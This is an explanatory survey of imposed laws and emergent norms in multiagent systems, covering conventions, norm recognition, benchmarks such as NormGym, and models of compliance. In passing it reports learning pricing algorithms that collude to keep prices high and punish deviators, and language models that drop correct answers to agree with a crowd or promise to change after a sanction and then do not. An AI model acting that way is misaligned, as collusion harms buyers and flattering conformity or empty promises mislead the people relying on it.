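# Imposed laws and emergent norms in societies of artificial agents

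## Legal norms, social norms and conventions among artificial agents

An artificial agent society, which computer scientists also call a multiagent system, is a set of autonomous programs that interact repeatedly and affect one another's results. Its members may be simulated drivers on a shared road network, warehouse robots, trading programs in an electronic market, or language-model agents, whose decisions come from a large language model. A program that works well alone can still interfere with others. For example, two robots may plan paths that cross at the same moment, or one may remove a part that the other was about to fetch. Examining a single program cannot reveal these conflicts, because they arise only when programs interact. They fit the definition of emergent behaviour in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), which is behaviour of a whole system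 that its individual components do not explain.

Norms can limit such interference. A norm is a standard of conduct that members of a society expect one another to follow but can break. A designer or authority may impose a norm, or it may emerge as agents adjust to one another. Many societies have both kinds at once. An imposed norm can strengthen the motives, expectations and mutual policing that sustain an existing practice, which is called crowding in. It can also weaken them, which economists call crowding out.

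### Origin, transmission and enforcement

A legal norm, or law, is a rule that a designer or authority states explicitly and imposes. A social norm arises from interaction among agents, who uphold it by how they react to one another. A convention is a pattern of behavior that each agent follows because the others do, such as keeping to one side of the road.

| | Legal norm | Social norm | Convention |
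|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | A designer or authority issues it | Repeated interaction | Repeated interaction, often from an accidental start |
| Transmission | Agents receive a stated rule, or their programmers build it in | Agents observe conduct and the reactions to it | Agents learn which action works with the partners they meet |
| What keeps it in force | Official sanctions or a technical barrier | Peer enforcement | Deviating alone costs the deviator |

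A sanction is a penalty for violating a norm or a reward for complying with one. In peer enforcement, ordinary members of the society apply sanctions, for example by refusing to cooperate with an offender.

The same behaviour can be a convention, a social norm and a legal norm at once. A driver who keeps left only to avoid a crash follows a convention. If other drivers sound their horns at anyone who strays, keeping left is also a social norm, and a statute with a fine makes it a legal norm too. Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget (2019), in *Norm emergence in multiagent systems*, separate laws from other norms by who established them and how they are enforced. Researchers distinguish social norms from conventions less consistently. Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, describe norms as conventions reinforced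 by social regulation or the threat of sanction, but then use the two words interchangeably for their own simulations. This is common, and many simulations of "norm emergence" are strictly speaking studies of conventions, because no agent in them ever punishes another.

Pricing algorithms can enforce norms on one another. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) discusses a 2020 simulation by Calvano and colleagues in which learning algorithms repeatedly set prices in a market. The algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to respond to any deviation with a temporary price war. This arrangement harms buyers, so a social norm is not necessarily good for society.

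### A barrier and a fine

Suppose that cars may not enter an intersection on a red light. The operator can make violations technically impossible by lowering a barrier across the lane, which is called regimentation. Enforcement leaves violations possible but attaches consequences to them, such as a fine for every car that enters on red.

The barrier works regardless of what drivers want, but it also stops ambulances. *Governing Governance* (2017), a dissertation on the design of institutions, makes the same objection with the example of a driver who has to exceed the speed limit in an emergency. It adds that regimentation is practical only if somebody can program the agents directly or build a physical obstacle. A fine lets the ambulance through, but somebody has to notice the violation, identify the car and collect the money, and the authority needs another rule for drivers who refuse to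 pay. In the dissertation's railway example, a passenger without a ticket owes a fine, and a guard throws them off the train if they refuse to pay it.

Software designers can also achieve perfect compliance by writing every agent so that it always obeys. Researchers disagree about whether the resulting system contains norms. Bench-Capon and Modgil, whose argument Morris-Martin and colleagues report, hold that it does not operate through norms. Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006), in *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, treat norms as soft constraints, and their definition of a normative multiagent system requires that agents can decide whether to follow the explicitly represented norms. On this view, the fine supports a norm, but the barrier at the intersection does not, because it is simply part of the road, like a wall.

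### Laws designed in advance

In one of the two traditions of research on rules for artificial agents, a designer sets the rules. At Stanford in the early 1990s, there was a plan to fill a new building with about a hundred mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. No single programmer could foresee every encounter, and if the robots had to negotiate each time two paths crossed, they might do little else. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) proposed a middle course, in which the society adopts "social laws", such as keeping to the right of the path, that each programmer obeys and can count on the others to obey. Although they are called "social", these laws are legal norms because a designer states and imposes them.

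A social law in their model is a list of pairs, each containing an action and a condition under which the law forbids it. The designer chooses a set of important states, and a law is useful if it guarantees that any agent can plan its way from one of these states to another whatever the other agents do. A stricter law makes the other agents more predictable but leaves each agent fewer actions to plan with. Finding a useful law automatically is NP-complete in general, so computer scientists widely believe that the problem has no fast general solution.

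The time a robot takes to cross a grid of *n* rows and *n* columns depends heavily on the traffic law. Under the simplest law, every robot moves constantly along one winding circuit through all the squares. This prevents collisions, but a robot may have to tour the whole grid to reach the next square, which takes a number of steps proportional to *n*². A more elaborate law sets up a coarser network of one-way lanes and gives priority at junctions to the first robot to arrive. It requires robots that can sense their immediate neighbours and a grid that is large relative to the number of robots. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that this law also prevents all collisions, and that a trip of about *n* steps takes roughly three times as long as it would on an empty grid.

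These guarantees hold only if all programmers abide by the law. In the formal model, a forbidden action leads to no next state, so the theory describes something close to regimentation. Tennenholtz (1998) later acknowledged that when each agent has a different designer, some laws may be irrational for an agent to accept, and that the theory had neglected whether laws remain stable under those conditions.

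### Conventions from repeated encounters

The other tradition concerns what agents can settle without a legislator. A designer may not know the society's characteristics in advance, or they may change. In *On the emergence of social conventions*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997) give the example of factory robots that have run for five years when a new part arrives. The robots can attach it with either of two widgets, but conversion costs are high if they choose differently. Both widgets were introduced after the robots were programmed, so the designer could not have specified one in the original rules.

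The situation is a coordination game in which two players each pick one of two actions, and both gain if their picks match and lose if they differ. In the 1997 model, agents meet in random pairs. Each agent considers only its own past payoffs, and switches when the other action has earned it a higher total over a set stretch of its memory. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that under this rule the probability of reaching a shared convention approaches 1 as the number of encounters grows, and that the agents never leave a convention once all of them have adopted it. They also showed that for any local rule of this kind, the number of encounters *n* agents need to reach a convention grows at least in proportion to *n* log *n*.

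The same guarantee covers the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. But in practice the rule was so slow in this game that its inventors judged it useless for most applications. Conventions emerge easily when no agent gains by deviating alone, but when one does, trial and error is a poor substitute for sanctions.

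In 2007 Sen and Airiau, in *Emergence of Norms Through Social Learning*, brought learning algorithms from artificial intelligence to the question. They contrasted social laws, which need enforcement from the top down, with norms that evolve from the bottom up and typically enforce themselves. Their agents learn from games against a changing series of partners, an arrangement they named social learning. A widely used method for such agents is Q-learning. The agent keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action in each situation. After acting, it moves the estimate for that action part of the way towards the reward it has just received. Most of the time it takes the action with the highest estimate, and now and then it tries another at random. (The full method also counts the rewards that later situations promise. In a game with a single recurring situation that term makes no difference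 to the choice and can be left out.)

This example shows a convention forming among four drivers, A to D. They meet in pairs on a narrow road, and each steers to its own left or right. If both choose the same side, they pass safely and each earns 4; otherwise each loses 1. Each driver estimates the reward for each side, starting at zero, and moves the estimate halfway towards the latest reward for that side. For simplicity, drivers never experiment, so they choose the side with the higher estimate, or pick at random if the two are equal. The table gives each driver's estimates after every round, left first and right second.

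| Round | Choices | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A left, B left; C right, D left | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 0, −0.5 | −0.5, 0 |
| 2 | A left, C left; B left, D right | 3, 0 | 0.5, 0 | 2, −0.5 | −0.5, −0.5 |
| 3 | A left, D left; B left, C left | 3.5, 0 | 2.25, 0 | 3, −0.5 | 1.75, −0.5 |

In the first round A and B match on the left, and their estimate for it rises from 0 to 2. C and D clash, and each switches to the side it has not yet tried. In the second round B clashes with D, and B's estimate for left falls from 2 to 0.5. This is still above zero, so B stays on the left. D now has two equal estimates and picks left by chance. If it had picked right, it would have lost again and switched to left a round later. After three rounds all four have a higher estimate for left than for right.

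If only the opening choices of A and B change, so that they match on the right, the same pairings and arithmetic lead everybody to choose the right, at most one round later. Neither side is better. A chance match in the first round gave one side a lead, and every later encounter with A or B spread it.

Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau (2007), in *Norm emergence in spatially constrained interactions*, ran the game with the same payoffs on a grid of 225 agents, using a more elaborate learning algorithm. The agents settled on the left in about as many runs as on the right. Agents that met only their nearest neighbours settled faster than agents that could meet anyone, because repeated meetings gave each agent more influence on its few partners. The researchers also added drivers that always kept right and never learned, which sped up the process only when there were two or more of them.

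### When a norm counts as having emerged

A norm emerges when a behaviour spreads without central command until a set share of agents follows it. Researchers disagree on the share. Morris-Martin and colleagues cite an earlier survey that found thresholds from 35 to 100 per cent, while the usual threshold in the work they reviewed themselves was 90 per cent.

Studies differ in the share of agents that must follow a norm before it counts as established, partly because the number of options differs. One study declared a norm as soon as it had more followers than any rival, which takes only a small share when there are many rivals. Zschache (2017), by contrast, counts a convention as established only if the decisions of all actors synchronise. Unanimity is hard to reach when agents keep experimenting, or when part of the network has little contact with the rest and keeps its own sub-convention.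 In simulations by Hu and Leung with tight communities and few links between them, each community settled on its own norm, but the population never settled on a shared one.

Some studies define a norm by average payoff instead of the share of agents who follow it. Mukherjee and colleagues declared a norm when the average payoff reached 3.5. With 4 for a match and −1 for a clash, nine encounters in ten must be matches to reach that average, which takes about 95 per cent of drivers on one side if partners meet at random. A 90 per cent threshold for encounters is therefore stricter than a 90 per cent threshold for drivers. Results also depend on the time limit. When Shoham and Tennenholtz ran 4,000 trials with 100 agents and stopped each after 800 encounters, 3,010 had passed 85 per cent agreement. When agents erased their memory after each change of action, the number rose to 3,298. Success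 rates from different studies are hard to compare unless the threshold and the cut-off are the same.

Most studies also record emergence when a behaviour crosses the threshold and do not measure how long it lasts, although it may later disappear. Shymanski and colleagues put a committed minority, which never changes its behaviour, among ordinary agents that follow the recent majority around them. Earlier estimates of the minority needed to overturn a convention mostly fall near 20 to 30 per cent of a population. In many of their simulated configurations with a moving minority, the old convention always fell eventually.

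A behaviour can be widespread without being a norm. Animals in a dry landscape may all drink at the one water source, and cars may all slow down for a pothole, because of their surroundings and not because of what the others do. Anagnou and Salge propose three tests for a norm. The behaviour must have become more uniform across the population. It should disappear when agents lose the means to reward or punish one another, unless they earlier upheld it by such means and have since internalised it. Repeated runs from similar conditions must also be able to produce different outcomes. High-frequency trading fails the last test because every market ends up in the same race for speed, even though firms do press one another to trade ever faster.

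The road game passes all three tests. A game that Ashery and colleagues ran in 2025 also passes, with reservations. In it, 24 language-model agents earned points for choosing the same name from a list of ten. Anagnou and Salge count the result as a norm because different runs settled on different names, although the group favoured some of them. Flint and colleagues later found that in large enough populations this preference decides the outcome every time, so the shared name fails the third test and is no longer a norm. The definition excludes some behaviour that a simple head count would admit, but it takes into account what holds a behaviour in place, which a head count cannot show.

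### How imposed and emergent norms meet

A law may require what an emergent norm already produces, as when parliament makes keeping left compulsory in a country where drivers already do so. Many laws have formalized existing practice in this way. The drivers behave the same before and after, so counting the cars that keep left cannot show whether the law or the habit now keeps them there. To find out, one would have to remove either the law or the habit and see whether drivers still kept left.

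A law and a norm can also conflict. If the speed limit on a road is 50 kilometres an hour but traffic moves at 70, a driver must either break the law and risk a fine from the authorities, or break the norm and be tailgated and honked at by other drivers.

Laws and norms can also fill gaps that the other leaves. Many traffic codes require a driver to give way to a car arriving from the right. When four cars reach a crossing together from four directions, each has another on its right and nobody may go. Shoham and Tennenholtz noted that naive rules of this kind quickly lead to deadlock among robots. Human drivers resolve it with a wave of the hand or a local habit of taking turns. Sen and Airiau described norms as a means of coordination for such cases, where laws do not constrain agents enough. *Norm Emergence Under Constrained Interactions in Diverse Societies* (Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau,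 2008) likewise presents emergent norms as a complement to societal rules. Silk, a later simulation of traffic conflicts, combines recommended rules with the agents' own acceptance or rejection of them. Laws can also fill gaps left by norms. If two districts have settled on opposite sides of the road and rarely meet, interaction alone may never bring them onto the same side, and a statute that sets one side for both removes the conflict at the border.

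## How agents recognise which norms are in force

An artificial agent that joins an established society cannot learn which norms are in force from the written rules alone. If a town's posted speed limit is 50 kilometres an hour but traffic moves at 70, a new driver cannot tell from the sign what speed others expect or whether anyone collects fines. Some norms may also be unwritten. The agent has to infer the norms from what others do, what they tell one another to do, and which acts are penalised.

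### From a message to a normative belief

EMIL-A is an agent design from a European research project on how norms arise and change. Cecconi, Andrighetto and Conte (2013), in *How Social Norms Can Make the World More Regular and Better*, describe how such an agent discovers a norm that its programmers did not supply. The procedure is the same for laws and social norms:

1. The agent receives a social input, which is either conduct it observes or a message. It registers who the input came from, who received it, which action it concerns and what type of input it is. Messages include plain assertions ("Paul drives at 50"), requests ("Could you slow down?"), statements of what one must, may or must not do, and judgements that some conduct is right or wrong.
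2. A "must" statement or a judgement of right and wrong creates a candidate normative belief, which the agent keeps in its working memory. "You must not exceed 50" would do so.
3. The agent looks for confirmation in what others do, assert and request. The candidate becomes a normative belief once the share of the population that complies passes a threshold. If no more matching inputs arrive within a fixed time, the agent drops the candidate.
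4. The agent stores the normative belief in long-term memory. The belief is that a certain action is obligatory, forbidden or permitted for certain agents in a certain situation.
5. The agent forms a normative goal if it expects that doing what the norm requires will also help it achieve a goal it already has.
6. The agent acts on the normative goal unless a more important goal conflicts with it.

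Steps 5 and 6 concern the decision to comply, which is a separate problem from recognition.

In this design, an agent comes to believe in a norm only after it hears someone say that agents should follow it and sees enough others comply, because only their compliance shows whether the norm is active. Suppose the threshold is 70 per cent. If eight drivers in ten keep to 50, the newcomer comes to believe in the limit. If only two in ten do, the limit remains a candidate and the newcomer eventually forgets it. If everyone drives at 70 but nobody says that one should, the agent forms no candidate, so it does not mistake a regularity for a norm.

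An EMIL-A agent can overlook a law that most agents break but an authority still enforces. For example, it would discard a speed limit that most drivers ignore, and then have to pay fines for speeding.

### How salience changes

An agent may hold several normative beliefs, and EMIL-A ranks them by salience, a measure of how active a norm is within a group and a given context. Villatoro, Andrighetto and colleagues (2011) quantify both recognition and salience in *Dynamic Sanctioning for Robust and Cost-Efficient Norm Compliance*. Their agents play a prisoner's dilemma and can then penalise a partner who defected. An agent recognises a norm of cooperation once it has heard at least two normative messages and observed ten acts that comply with the norm or defend it. Messages count only if the sender also cooperates.

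After each round the agent adds up the cues it has registered, each with its own weight:

| Cue | Weight |
|---|---|
| The agent itself complies or violates | +0.99 or −0.99 |
| Another agent complies | +0.33 |
| A violation goes unpunished | −0.66 |
| Someone imposes a bare penalty | +0.33 |
| Someone imposes a penalty and says that it is for breaking a norm | +0.99 |
| Someone states the norm explicitly | +0.99 |

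The agent divides the total by its number of neighbours and a scaling constant, and adds the result to the old salience. Salience stays between 0 and 1. For example, an agent that complies, sees six others comply and sees four violations go unpunished has a total of 0.99 + 1.98 − 2.64 = 0.33. If somebody penalises one of the four violators and explains why, the total rises sixfold to 1.98.

In Villatoro and colleagues' model, one unpunished violation lowers a norm's salience as much as two observed acts of compliance raise it. Leaving aside the agent's own conduct, a norm without enforcement or reminders therefore loses salience once more than a third of the others break it. The loss is gradual, and a highly salient norm can keep agents cooperating for some time after penalties stop. Villatoro and colleagues tuned the model's weights with data from research on humans and virtual agents in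 an equivalent game, so the one-third figure may not apply elsewhere.

### The three-colour simulation

Cecconi and colleagues tested whether agents that recognise norms produce a different kind of order from agents that merely imitate. Their agents move around a grid and colour each cell they stand on red, black or grey. All aim to minimise interference with the colours already nearby and to match their neighbours. Norm-recognising agents can also send messages such as "You must use grey", and may use the colour their most salient norm prescribes.

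A new cell interferes with every cell in view that has a different colour. The interference is 2 between red and black, and 0.75 between grey and either of them. If an agent sees four red, three black and two grey cells, a new red cell would cause interference of 7.5, a black one 9.5 and a grey one 5.25. Grey causes the least interference here, but where every cell in view is red, another red one causes none, so a colour that dominates by chance can stay dominant.

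Without norm-recognising agents, every run ended in a single colour, which could be any of the three. With them, the final grid contained more grey. The number of runs that ended in two colours also rose in proportion to the share of these agents, and grey was always one of the two. Each result is an average of 30 repetitions. Cecconi and colleagues conclude that imitation is enough to produce regularity but does not ensure a socially desirable result.

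The simulation provides limited evidence for EMIL-A as a whole because it implements only the recognition module. The agents' decisions follow directly from the norms they recognise, so the experiment does not test how they adopt a norm as a goal or weigh it against other goals. Grey counts as the better outcome only because of the interference weights the designers chose.

### Inferring rules from conduct

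Unlike a threshold, which gives a yes-or-no answer, a probability can record how sure an agent is that a norm is in force. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) give a newcomer a list of candidate rules and a prior probability that each is in force, set before it has seen anyone act. When another agent acts, the newcomer compares how likely the act would be with and without the rule. For example, an agent that leaves ripe apples on someone else's land gives up a reward, and a rule against taking them would explain why.

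To estimate these likelihoods, the newcomer calculates each action's value to an agent that wants rewards but incurs a penalty for breaking the rule. It then assumes that agents choose each action with a probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value, so they are more likely to choose better actions but sometimes choose poor ones.

The newcomer also assumes that all the other agents share one set of norms and know it for certain. This may be false, since some of them may be newcomers too, but the assumption lets the newcomer pool its observations of everyone without having to infer what each agent believes about the norms.

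The road sign can serve as an example, with invented numbers. The newcomer starts with a belief of 80 per cent that the limit of 50 is in force. Obeying the limit has a value of 0. Speeding has a value of 1 if the limit is not in force, and of −1 if it is, because breaking a norm costs 2. The formula then gives a driver a 73 per cent chance of speeding if the limit is not in force and a 27 per cent chance if it is. When the first car speeds past, the newcomer's belief in the limit becomes

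0.27 × 0.8 / (0.27 × 0.8 + 0.73 × 0.2) ≈ 0.60.

The same calculation for each further car gives the following beliefs:

| Car | Conduct | Belief that the limit is in force |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 80% |
| 1 | Speeds | 60% |
| 2 | Speeds | 35% |
| 3 | Speeds | 17% |
| 4 | Obeys | 35% |
| 5 | Speeds | 17% |

An agent that follows any rule it considers more likely than not would obey the sign on arrival and stop obeying it after the second car. A penalty could reverse this. Suppose the police stop the fifth car, and that they stop one speeding driver in 20 if the limit is in force but only one in 1,000 if it is not. The stop is 50 times as likely if the limit is in force, so the newcomer's belief that it is in force rises from 17 to 91 per cent. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan did not include sanctions in their experiments, but they point out that a sanction is both evidence that a norm exists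 and a reason to comply. A single probability cannot represent a limit that the police enforce but most drivers ignore. The agent would need one belief about what others do and another about what draws a penalty.

The experiments used a game in which agents harvest apples that regrow more slowly as a river gets dirtier. Three experienced agents followed five norms, one of which required cleaners to clean the river when more than 30 per cent of it was dirty. A learner had 300 steps to pick out these norms from 68 candidates. Because 68 rules can form about 3 × 10²⁰ sets, the learner updated its belief in each rule separately, as if no other rule existed.

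On average, the learner found 83 per cent of the active norms, while earlier methods that learn from reward alone needed millions of steps. However, only 32 per cent of the rules it accepted were active norms. Some of the false rules arose from chance features of the environment. For example, the learner concluded that agents must not move when the river is more than 55 per cent dirty, because regular cleaning meant that it never saw anyone do so. Other false rules overlapped with rules it had already accepted.

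The learner also missed a real norm, which obliged farmers to pay the cleaners in apples. A farmer first had to catch up with its cleaner and often failed, and trying but failing to follow a rule looks much like ignoring it. At the end, the learner's belief in this obligation averaged only 40 per cent.

Agents can create norms by assuming that they already share some. Three learners that started without any norms tried out possible rules, took one another's behaviour as evidence and converged on a common set. Many of these rules served no purpose. Agents can also lose norms that they rarely see in practice. In a population where newcomers gradually replaced older agents, a ban on picking apples where few were left survived even when agents lived only 50 steps, but the agents eventually forgot all the obligations, even when they lived 600 steps.

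### Finding the authority that others follow

When a society has several sources of rules, a newcomer has to find out whose rulings the others enforce. *Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Blair and colleagues, 2024) places an agent based on OpenAI's language model GPT-4 in a fictional farming community called Skymeadow. At each step, one or more chieftains announce which fruit everyone should harvest. The other residents follow a fixed program and criticise anyone whose choice of fruit is wrong by the residents' own standard. The newcomer's only instruction about its conduct is to be a good citizen.

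Adding the normative module makes the newcomer ask whether the community would criticise a possible action and whether each chieftain would. The weighted majority algorithm, a learning method, then gives more weight to chieftains whose verdicts match the community's. In a common version, the agent halves a source's weight after each wrong prediction, so a chieftain who is wrong three times would drop to an eighth of the original weight.

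In one experiment, the only chieftain told everyone to pick apples, but all the other residents picked another fruit and criticised anyone who obeyed. The newcomer with the module still picked apples part of the time when there was one resident besides the chieftain, but almost stopped when there were five. A newcomer without the module kept picking many apples despite the criticism.

In another experiment, several chieftains gave instructions, and the residents followed one of them. The newcomer with the module followed the same chieftain in at least 90 per cent of its harvests in every configuration. Without the module, the newcomer often failed to do so, especially when there were few residents to criticise it.

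The experiments were small, with three trials per configuration and only four to eight steps per run. The criticism was also unusually informative, because some residents named the chieftain whose guidance the newcomer had ignored, whereas a driver who honks does not indicate which rule was broken. The results show that GPT-4 could identify an authority if the programmers told it what to look for.

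### How well current models infer unfamiliar norms

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a harder test. A newcomer enters a simulated café with six to ten agents in all and has a simple task, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. A hidden norm applies, and the newcomer can break it at any time. Any agent that breaks the norm gets a red X that everyone can see. The newcomer loses 20 points each time it breaks the norm and earns 10 for completing a goal.

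The 50 norms are arbitrary, so that a model cannot recall a custom from its training. After 200 steps of learning, the newcomer's stated belief about the norm is final. It must then complete new tasks in the same café and in other places, such as a bank or a library. The table shows the percentage of café tests that each of the three best models completed without a violation.

| Family of norms | Number | Example | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
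|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Leave only by the left door | 69.4 | 69.4 | 36.1 |
| Procedure | 11 | Move only on even-numbered turns | 48.5 | 45.5 | 0.0 |
| Coordination | 16 | Queue in a zigzag | 66.7 | 20.8 | 37.5 |
| Allocation | 11 | Use the door assigned to one's shirt colour | 30.3 | 48.5 | 15.2 |
| All | 50 | | 55.3 | 44.0 | 24.0 |

Four smaller open models did far worse. Ministral-3-8B scored 3.3 per cent and Qwen3-VL-8B 1.3 per cent, while GLM-4.6V-Flash and Llama-3.2-11B never succeeded. Claude Opus 5 still scored 51.3 per cent in unfamiliar places, so what it had learned did not depend on one floor plan.

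The main difficulty was finding the norm. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its score rose from 44.0 to 90.7 per cent. Human participants reached 88.0 per cent, but this figure uses only the best performance on each of 25 norms, so it shows that people can solve the tasks but doesn't measure how well a typical person would do.

The models' beliefs improved most after they were penalised themselves, less after another agent received a red X, and hardly at all when others complied. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must keep at least a certain distance from members of other groups. It saw 173 unpenalised moves that broke this supposed rule, but revised this belief only after it was penalised itself. A Bayesian learner would have abandoned the belief much earlier. Most human participants reported relying on watching others, either alone or together with their own penalties.

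Models also inferred rules that did not exist, as Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner had. In Claude Opus 5's final beliefs, 43 per cent of the separate rules had no basis in the true norm. Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on some norms and tested it on others from the same family. Its success rate rose from zero to only 13.7 per cent at best, and it still learned almost nothing from other agents' behaviour.

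A model might still succeed by copying everything it sees, without working out which behaviour the norm requires. To test this, Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an extra, irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model kept its perfect score on six of the eight.

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) found much more copying in a different setting. Their newcomer answers difficult exam questions and benefits from seeing the other agents' solutions. The others share these only if the newcomer's message follows a hidden norm, such as including a certain symbol. Otherwise they reply "No response." A newcomer with only a memory of earlier discussions mostly failed to learn the 48 norms. Adding a module to infer or imitate the norm helped, but unevenly.

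Wynn and colleagues then gave individual members habits that nobody enforced. Newcomers that followed the real norm more often also copied more of these habits. In one case the module correctly identified a lightning symbol as required, but also listed a star and two words that only individual agents used. A limit of 200 words did not make the newcomers more selective, even when the habits included opening with a sonnet. When the module used the strongest model, both accuracy and norm-following fell by more than half.

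The two findings are compatible because NormGym shows who broke the norm and when, whereas "No response" does not show what was wrong with a message. Li and colleagues also ran their check with a stronger model, and only on norms it had already mastered. Copying is therefore more likely where sanctions are vague, as they often are among people.

### What counts as a norm in a language model

Researchers disagree about whether such tests capture norms. Li and colleagues define a norm as a public classification of behaviour as permissible or not, backed by visible sanctions. Anagnou and Salge focus on how a group maintains a behaviour, and therefore reject two common approaches.

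Anagnou and Salge argue that definitions of norm emergence written for designed agents do not fit language models. These definitions usually combine a threshold of adoption with a known mechanism for spreading the behaviour, such as learning or punishment. Programmers can inspect an EMIL-A agent's memory for a normative belief, but nobody built a comparable component into language models. Anagnou and Salge also oppose looking only for human abilities, such as reasoning about what others believe, because models might sustain norms by other means. A threshold can still show that a group of models has converged, because counting adopters does not depend on how the agents work.

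In an experiment by Zhu and colleagues (2025), a model read a transcript of invented participants who all gave the same wrong answer, and it often abandoned its own correct answer to agree with them. Anagnou and Salge argue that this conformity is not a norm under their definition, because lines of text cannot respond to the model, reward it or punish it. They attribute the conformity to the human writing on which the model was trained. In a later study by Bito and colleagues, five of six models conformed more when the supposed social pressure was greater, for example when their vote was not secret. If real agents could react to dissent, the same tendency might develop into a norm.

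By this standard, NormGym's rules are not social norms either. The program detects violations and deducts points, and the other agents never decide to punish anyone. The rules resemble a law that an authority enforces but has not published. The agents in Wynn and colleagues' experiment come closer to peer enforcement because they withhold their answers from violators, but they were instructed to do so.

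NormGym measures how well a single agent can discover a rule when it knows it will lose points for violations. Agents that score low might still form norms of their own as a group. In the naming game of Ashery and colleagues, language-model agents agreed on a shared name even though each remembered only its last five encounters.

Outside the laboratory, an agent may have no score to determine which of its conflicting aims matters more. For example, an agent that buys supplies for a company may have instructions to get a good deal while its training inclines it to be helpful to the seller. Anagnou and Salge propose investigating what influences models in such cases by comparing their behaviour with and without explicit payoffs, and before and after fine-tuning. They also recommend measuring what agents do after a sanction, because a language model may apologise and promise to change but then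 behave as before.

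## How agents weigh compliance against violation

An agent that has recognised a norm still has to decide whether to follow it. A driver may know that the police enforce a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour and still exceed it. Some designers have the agent weigh the advantages of a violation against the disadvantages. Others rank the agent's motives and have it act on the highest-ranked one. The two methods can lead to different conduct, especially when a law and a social norm conflict.

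### Adding up the costs

In 2001 Boella and Lesmo proposed that an agent weigh the cost of obeying a norm against the expected cost of the sanctions for breaking it. Criado Pacheco, in *Using Norms To Control Open Multi-Agent Systems*, counts their design among the first that let agents decide for themselves whether to comply. If the legal penalty and the reactions of other agents each have their own term, the agent complies when

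*g* ≤ *pF* + *qS* + *c*.

The gain from violating the norm is *g*. The agent expects a legal penalty of size *F* with probability *p*, and a peer sanction that lowers its payoff by *S* with probability *q*. The agent's internal penalty for violating, such as guilt, is *c*.

Suppose that a driver would save time worth €8 by driving at 70 where the limit is 50. The fine is €100 and the police catch 4 per cent of speeding drivers, so the expected fine is €4. Most other drivers keep to 50, and there is a 50 per cent chance that they will sound their horns at someone who speeds. The driver would pay €6 to avoid this, so the expected peer sanction is €3. The driver would also pay €2 to avoid feeling guilty. The total of €9 exceeds the €8 gain, so the driver keeps to the limit. Without the other drivers' disapproval, the total would be €6 and the driver would speed.

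The probability of a penalty depends on the enforcers as well as on the rule. Boella and Lesmo treated enforcers as agents with their own motives and a limited ability to detect violations. In the example, the police might notice one speeding driver in ten and choose to stop 40 per cent of those, which gives the 4 per cent chance of a penalty. A driver may therefore speed because the police are unlikely to notice, or unlikely to act if they do.

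The agent's own cost can sustain a norm even without a sanction. Bench-Capon's *Analysing Norms with Transition Systems* illustrates this with a story from Ullmann-Margalit's work on social norms. Two machine gunners have to delay an enemy until reinforcements arrive, but each is safer if he runs away. The army could chain them to their guns (regimentation), shoot deserters (which raises *F*), or train soldiers to be so loyal to their comrades and regiment that they would rather die than desert (which raises *c*).

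The terms may also affect one another. Suppose speeding carries no fine at first, and only a peer sanction of €3 and guilt of €2 deter it. A driver who would gain €4.50 complies. The authorities then introduce a fine with an expected cost of €4. If other drivers now leave enforcement to the police, and the driver no longer feels guilty because speeding has a fixed fine, the total falls from €5 to €4 and the driver speeds, so the law has crowded out the social norm. If the fine instead makes other drivers more willing to protest, *q* rises and the law crowds in the norm. The formula allows both outcomes but cannot predict which will occur, because it takes each term as given.

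It also requires the agent to measure fines, embarrassment and guilt in one unit, and to estimate two probabilities for which it may have little evidence. An agent that suffers no internal penalty for violating a norm has no reason to comply if it knows nothing about enforcement. Criado Pacheco makes this objection to a later design by López y López, in which only material sanctions and rewards sustain norms.

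### When convention demands what the law forbids

In the first example, other drivers supported the law. On a road where traffic moves at 70, they instead penalise anyone who keeps to 50. The peer sanction then falls on compliance and moves to the other side of the comparison. The driver keeps to the limit only if

*g* + *qS* ≤ *pF* + *c*.

| | Traffic moves at 50 | Traffic moves at 70 |
|---|---|---|
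| Gain from driving at 70 | €8 | €8 |
| Expected peer sanction | €3 for speeding | €3 for obeying |
| Expected fine | €4 | €4 |
| Guilt about breaking the law | €2 | €2 |
| Total in favour of speeding | €8 | €11 |
| Total in favour of obeying | €9 | €6 |
| Decision | Obey | Speed |

The law, the police and the driver's conscience are the same in both cases, but the balance shifts by €6, twice the expected peer sanction, because other drivers now sanction compliance instead of violation. A fine of €75 is enough to make this driver comply when traffic moves at 50, but when it moves at 70 the fine has to be €225, unless the police catch more drivers.

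The driver may also feel uncomfortable about holding up everyone else, and then part of *c* also moves to the other side of the comparison. Bench-Capon treats obeying the law and conforming to a social convention as separate values. An agent may care more about either, and the two may conflict, as in gang culture.

These differences matter to a program that makes decisions for people in several countries. In *Human-inspired model for norm compliance decision making*, Criado, Argente and colleagues (2013) give the example of a program that plans car journeys, including the speed on each stretch. They cite research suggesting that national culture influences drivers more than formal law does, so the same traffic rule can have different effects from country to country. Users could tell the program how strictly to follow each rule, but they would have to do so again whenever the rules changed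 or the route entered another region. Criado and colleagues therefore want the program to weigh norms much as its user would.

In this model, the agent calculates its willingness to comply with a norm as a weighted average of three scores, each between −1 and 1. The first measures how far compliance helps or hinders the user's desires. The second covers the rewards and sanctions the agent expects from others, and the third covers emotions such as shame and pride. If the average is above a set threshold, the agent forms a desire to comply. If it is below the negative of that threshold, the agent forms a desire to violate the norm. In between, the agent ignores the norm.

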